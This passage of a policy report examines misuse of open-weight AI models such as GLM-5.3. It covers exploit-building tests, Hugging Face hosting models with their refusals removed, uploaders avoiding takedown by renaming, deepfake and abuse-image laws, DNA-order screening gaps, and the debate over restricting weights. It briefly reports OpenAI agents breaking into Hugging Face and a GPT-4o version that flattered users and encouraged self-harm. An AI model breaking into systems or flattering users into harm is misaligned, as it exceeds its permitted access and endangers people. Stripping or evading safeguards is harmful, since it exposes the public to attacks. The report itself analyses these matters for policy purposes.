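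Two weeks is also a short time to repair software. The organisations that used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws had a much longer head start, because 143 days passed between its announcement on 7 April and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. But no head start helps with flaws that programmers have yet to introduce, or fixes they have yet to publish.

GLM-5.3's licence allows commercial use and fine-tuning. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that a company must pass a security review only if it has more than $10 billion in annual revenue and wants to offer the model as a service. This requirement covers the largest cloud companies but not the many smaller ones that host models, and a criminal would ignore the licence. The file's size is a better barrier for now. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 GB (about 2.3 bits per weight), which is 1.7 times the memory of the best-equipped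 MacBook Pro.

A delay is still useful because it gives the developer a last chance to change its plans. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, a hosted model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. When outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

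### Removing models from Hugging Face

Most people get open-weight models from Hugging Face, so the site can make harmful versions harder to find. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. They made up roughly 0.3% of the models on the site.

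People may have lawful reasons to remove a model's refusals. A security specialist may need a model that will discuss an attack, and a novelist may need one that will describe a murder. A developer of software for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the software simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how a small part of a model's internals can control refusals, said he was torn about models altered this way.

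Hugging Face sometimes removes models. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3, which users could get after accepting some conditions. Other models advertised for attacks also stayed online, and the company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only one of them. This suggests that an uploader may be able to avoid removal just by choosing a less explicit name.

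Sexual deepfakes are another problem for Hugging Face. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) describes an investigation of models that make such images without the consent of the people shown. According to the article's summary, most of Hugging Face's models would do this, but that cannot be true of the whole site because many models there do not produce images.

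Bans on one site can also move models to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a host for image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Users can turn to hosts in other countries, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or share files directly, as they did with the original LLaMA. Removal therefore mainly stops casual users. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but this is different from offering the altered models to everyone.

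The chipmaker Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, which it bought for $13 billion, according to *Nvidia releases AI safety software* (Nellis, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open-weight models, so it benefits when people have many such models to choose from. However, a government can pressure a large American company much more easily than it can pressure thousands of anonymous uploaders.

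### Identity checks for rented servers

Cloud companies can check who rents their computers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not completed the rule when President Biden left office a year later. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a similar scheme in 2023 for customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model.

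Both reporting plans would miss most of the misuse described earlier. Running GLM-5.3 on eight chips for 48 hours, the time limit for each Firefox exploit, takes 384 chip-hours. The s1 team used 394 chip-hours for a comparison run on mathematics problems and other exam questions. A cloud company that counted only chip-hours could not tell these two uses apart.

Checking every customer's identity would help police trace an attack afterwards, but criminals could use stolen documents or rent from a company abroad. Companies that host the model itself could do more, because they can read the requests, but none of the hosts stopped the Firefox tests. Someone who runs the model on a laptop avoids all these checks.

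### Laws against tools for making sexual images

A ban on possessing a tool can apply to a model that never leaves a laptop. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images. The definition of a generator includes programs and electronic information made or adapted for this purpose, so it can cover a fine-tuned image model or a LoRA add-on. It does not cover an ordinary image model just because someone could misuse it.

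Testers risk breaking the law if they check whether a model can produce such images. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let authorised AI companies and child protection organisations run these tests.

Britain has also acted against fake nudes of adults. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. That offence took effect in February 2026. In December 2025 the government announced plans to ban "nudify" tools. The ban would let police act against a supplier without first identifying a victim.

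The main American law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. South Korea went further in September 2024 and made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison.

American law protects some private use. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed one charge against the Wisconsin man accused of generating abuse images on his laptop. The judge relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the possession of obscene material at home. The charges of producing and distributing the images remained, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

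Police have to find the laptop before they can enforce the law, and they usually find it because the offender has shared images, paid for something or contacted a child. Someone who does none of these things leaves little evidence, so the new offences will probably have more effect on people who sell or share the tools.

### Screening DNA orders

Anyone who wants to make a virus from a computer-generated design needs the physical DNA, which most laboratories buy from specialist companies. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check the customer. This screening works the same way whether the design came from a laptop, a hosted model or a textbook.

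The checks have serious gaps. In an experiment approved by the FBI and published in 2024, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

AI can also design proteins that the screening software can miss but that might still be dangerous. Microsoft researchers and their partners tested this in 2025 on computer-generated variants of 72 harmful proteins. One screening program missed more than three-quarters of the variants. After its developers and others updated their software, the programs caught an average of 97% of those most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so their true danger is unknown. Updating the software took months and did not require control over any AI model.

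Screening DNA orders remains voluntary in much of the world. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, but the government missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory checks in December 2025. Even a strict law would leave some gaps, because laboratories can buy machines that make DNA in-house. Chemical weapons need different controls, chiefly on the sale of ingredients.

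### Using the capability lag to prepare

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that limiting access becomes less practical as models get cheaper, so societies also need to adapt to their spread. It divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and repairing the damage. For example, a law against abuse-image generators aims to prevent harmful use, a spam filter defends against it and a refund for a fraud victim helps repair the damage.

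Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a similar argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She calls the time between a frontier model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". In her view, governments and companies should use this time to strengthen their defences, because they cannot keep the ability scarce for long.

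The time actually available is shorter than the lag:

time to prepare = capability lag − time to notice the ability − time to put defences in place

Defenders have longer to prepare for laptop models than for the largest open-weight ones. If laptop models trail the frontier by 11 to 22 months on unfamiliar work, the hacking ability that Mythos Preview showed in April 2026 would reach a good laptop between March 2027 and February 2028. This extrapolation is rough because hacking ability may spread faster or slower than other abilities.

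Software makers can still shorten the patch gap, the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users. Ament and colleagues put the number of Firefox users at 200 million, all of whom depend on how quickly Mozilla delivers fixes. GLM-5.3 needed at least 12 hours to build each exploit, so a gap of less than 12 hours would have defeated all six attacks. A faster model would leave less time. The study also recommends not publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine, according to the Russian article *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026).

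Banks can stop fraud without knowing whether AI was involved. In 2023 the FBI's recovery team tried to block $758 million in fraudulent transfers and froze $538 million of it, or 71%. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most individual victims of payment scams, up to £85,000 each. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives both a reason to question a suspicious transfer.

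A simple question can also expose an impersonator. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up. A company can make such checks routine by requiring staff to call back on a known number before they send money.

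Detecting AI-generated material is less dependable. In July 2023, OpenAI withdrew its tool for recognising AI-written text because it was too inaccurate. Developers can make a model add hidden marks to its output, but someone running their own copy can often remove them. Police and platforms find known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on record to match.

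Defences also differ in how long they take. A browser maker can release a fix within days, but legislation often takes years. Stability AI published the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, two and a half years before the British government introduced its offence of possessing a tool for generating abuse images. For harms like these, the lag before an ability spreads from frontier models to laptops is useful only if lawmakers begin work during it.

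### Whether to restrict open weights

People who want restrictions stress above all that a release is permanent. On 17 August 2026, three days after GLM-5.3's announcement, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models with such strong hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

OpenAI competes with these models. Its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, so keeping weights private does not prevent every accident. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds some evidence against the warning. In July, US and British government testers tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-building tasks, and it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target. The best closed models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards off. This result soon became less reassuring, because GLM-5.3 appeared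 a month later and scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

Opponents of restrictions argue that defenders need open models too. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because safeguards on American frontier models blocked the work. Z.ai claims its models have found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. It has also offered to scan open-source projects, whose volunteer programmers rarely qualify for restricted programmes like Anthropic's.

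Restrictions could also concentrate power. If only a few companies could offer capable models, they would decide who may use them, for what purpose and at what price. Small firms would lose cheap hosted copies and the option of keeping confidential files on their own machines. Students and independent researchers could no longer examine the workings of strong models. Casper and colleagues, who take the dangers seriously, note that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

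Lambert thinks some warnings about Claude Mythos went too far. One podcast host had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. Lambert expected an open release to speed up existing trends in hacking rather than cause a sudden break. In October 2026 he reconsidered his view and gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He still expects companies to manage, and sees the heavy workload of emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working. Hospitals and small manufacturers with old equipment may find it harder to keep up than the technology companies he has in mind.

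A restriction in one country would have limited effect. The best open-weight model in early December came from China's Moonshot AI, so Americans could still have downloaded it even if the United States had banned such releases. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would work better, and both have reason to fear attacks on their hospitals and banks. Z.ai's delay suggests that Chinese developers also worry about what they publish, although two weeks of testing does not commit them to withholding a dangerous model.

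The case for restrictions is strongest for a small number of very capable models that have shown a specific dangerous ability in tests. Withholding one of those models could give defenders months to prepare. It would do nothing about fraud or fake nudes, since people already have the models they need for both. Most small businesses would be unaffected at first, because few of them need a model that can attack a browser. The burden would grow later, when ordinary laptop models reached the same ability and the rule began to cover those models too.

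American policy has favoured open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of some advanced models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages companies to release open-weight models, partly so that other countries build on American technology. By August 2026 Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models. The bills before Congress would allow the government to block some releases.

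The EU's AI Act also favours open licences, except for models that pose a systemic risk. China promotes open-weight models too, and its 2025 plan for global AI governance calls for more international sharing. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, so they do not apply to a developer just for publishing a model's weights. But a government-backed safety framework from September 2025 warns that criminals could misuse open models. Wagner sees Z.ai's delay as a sign that Chinese companies are getting better at managing this risk.
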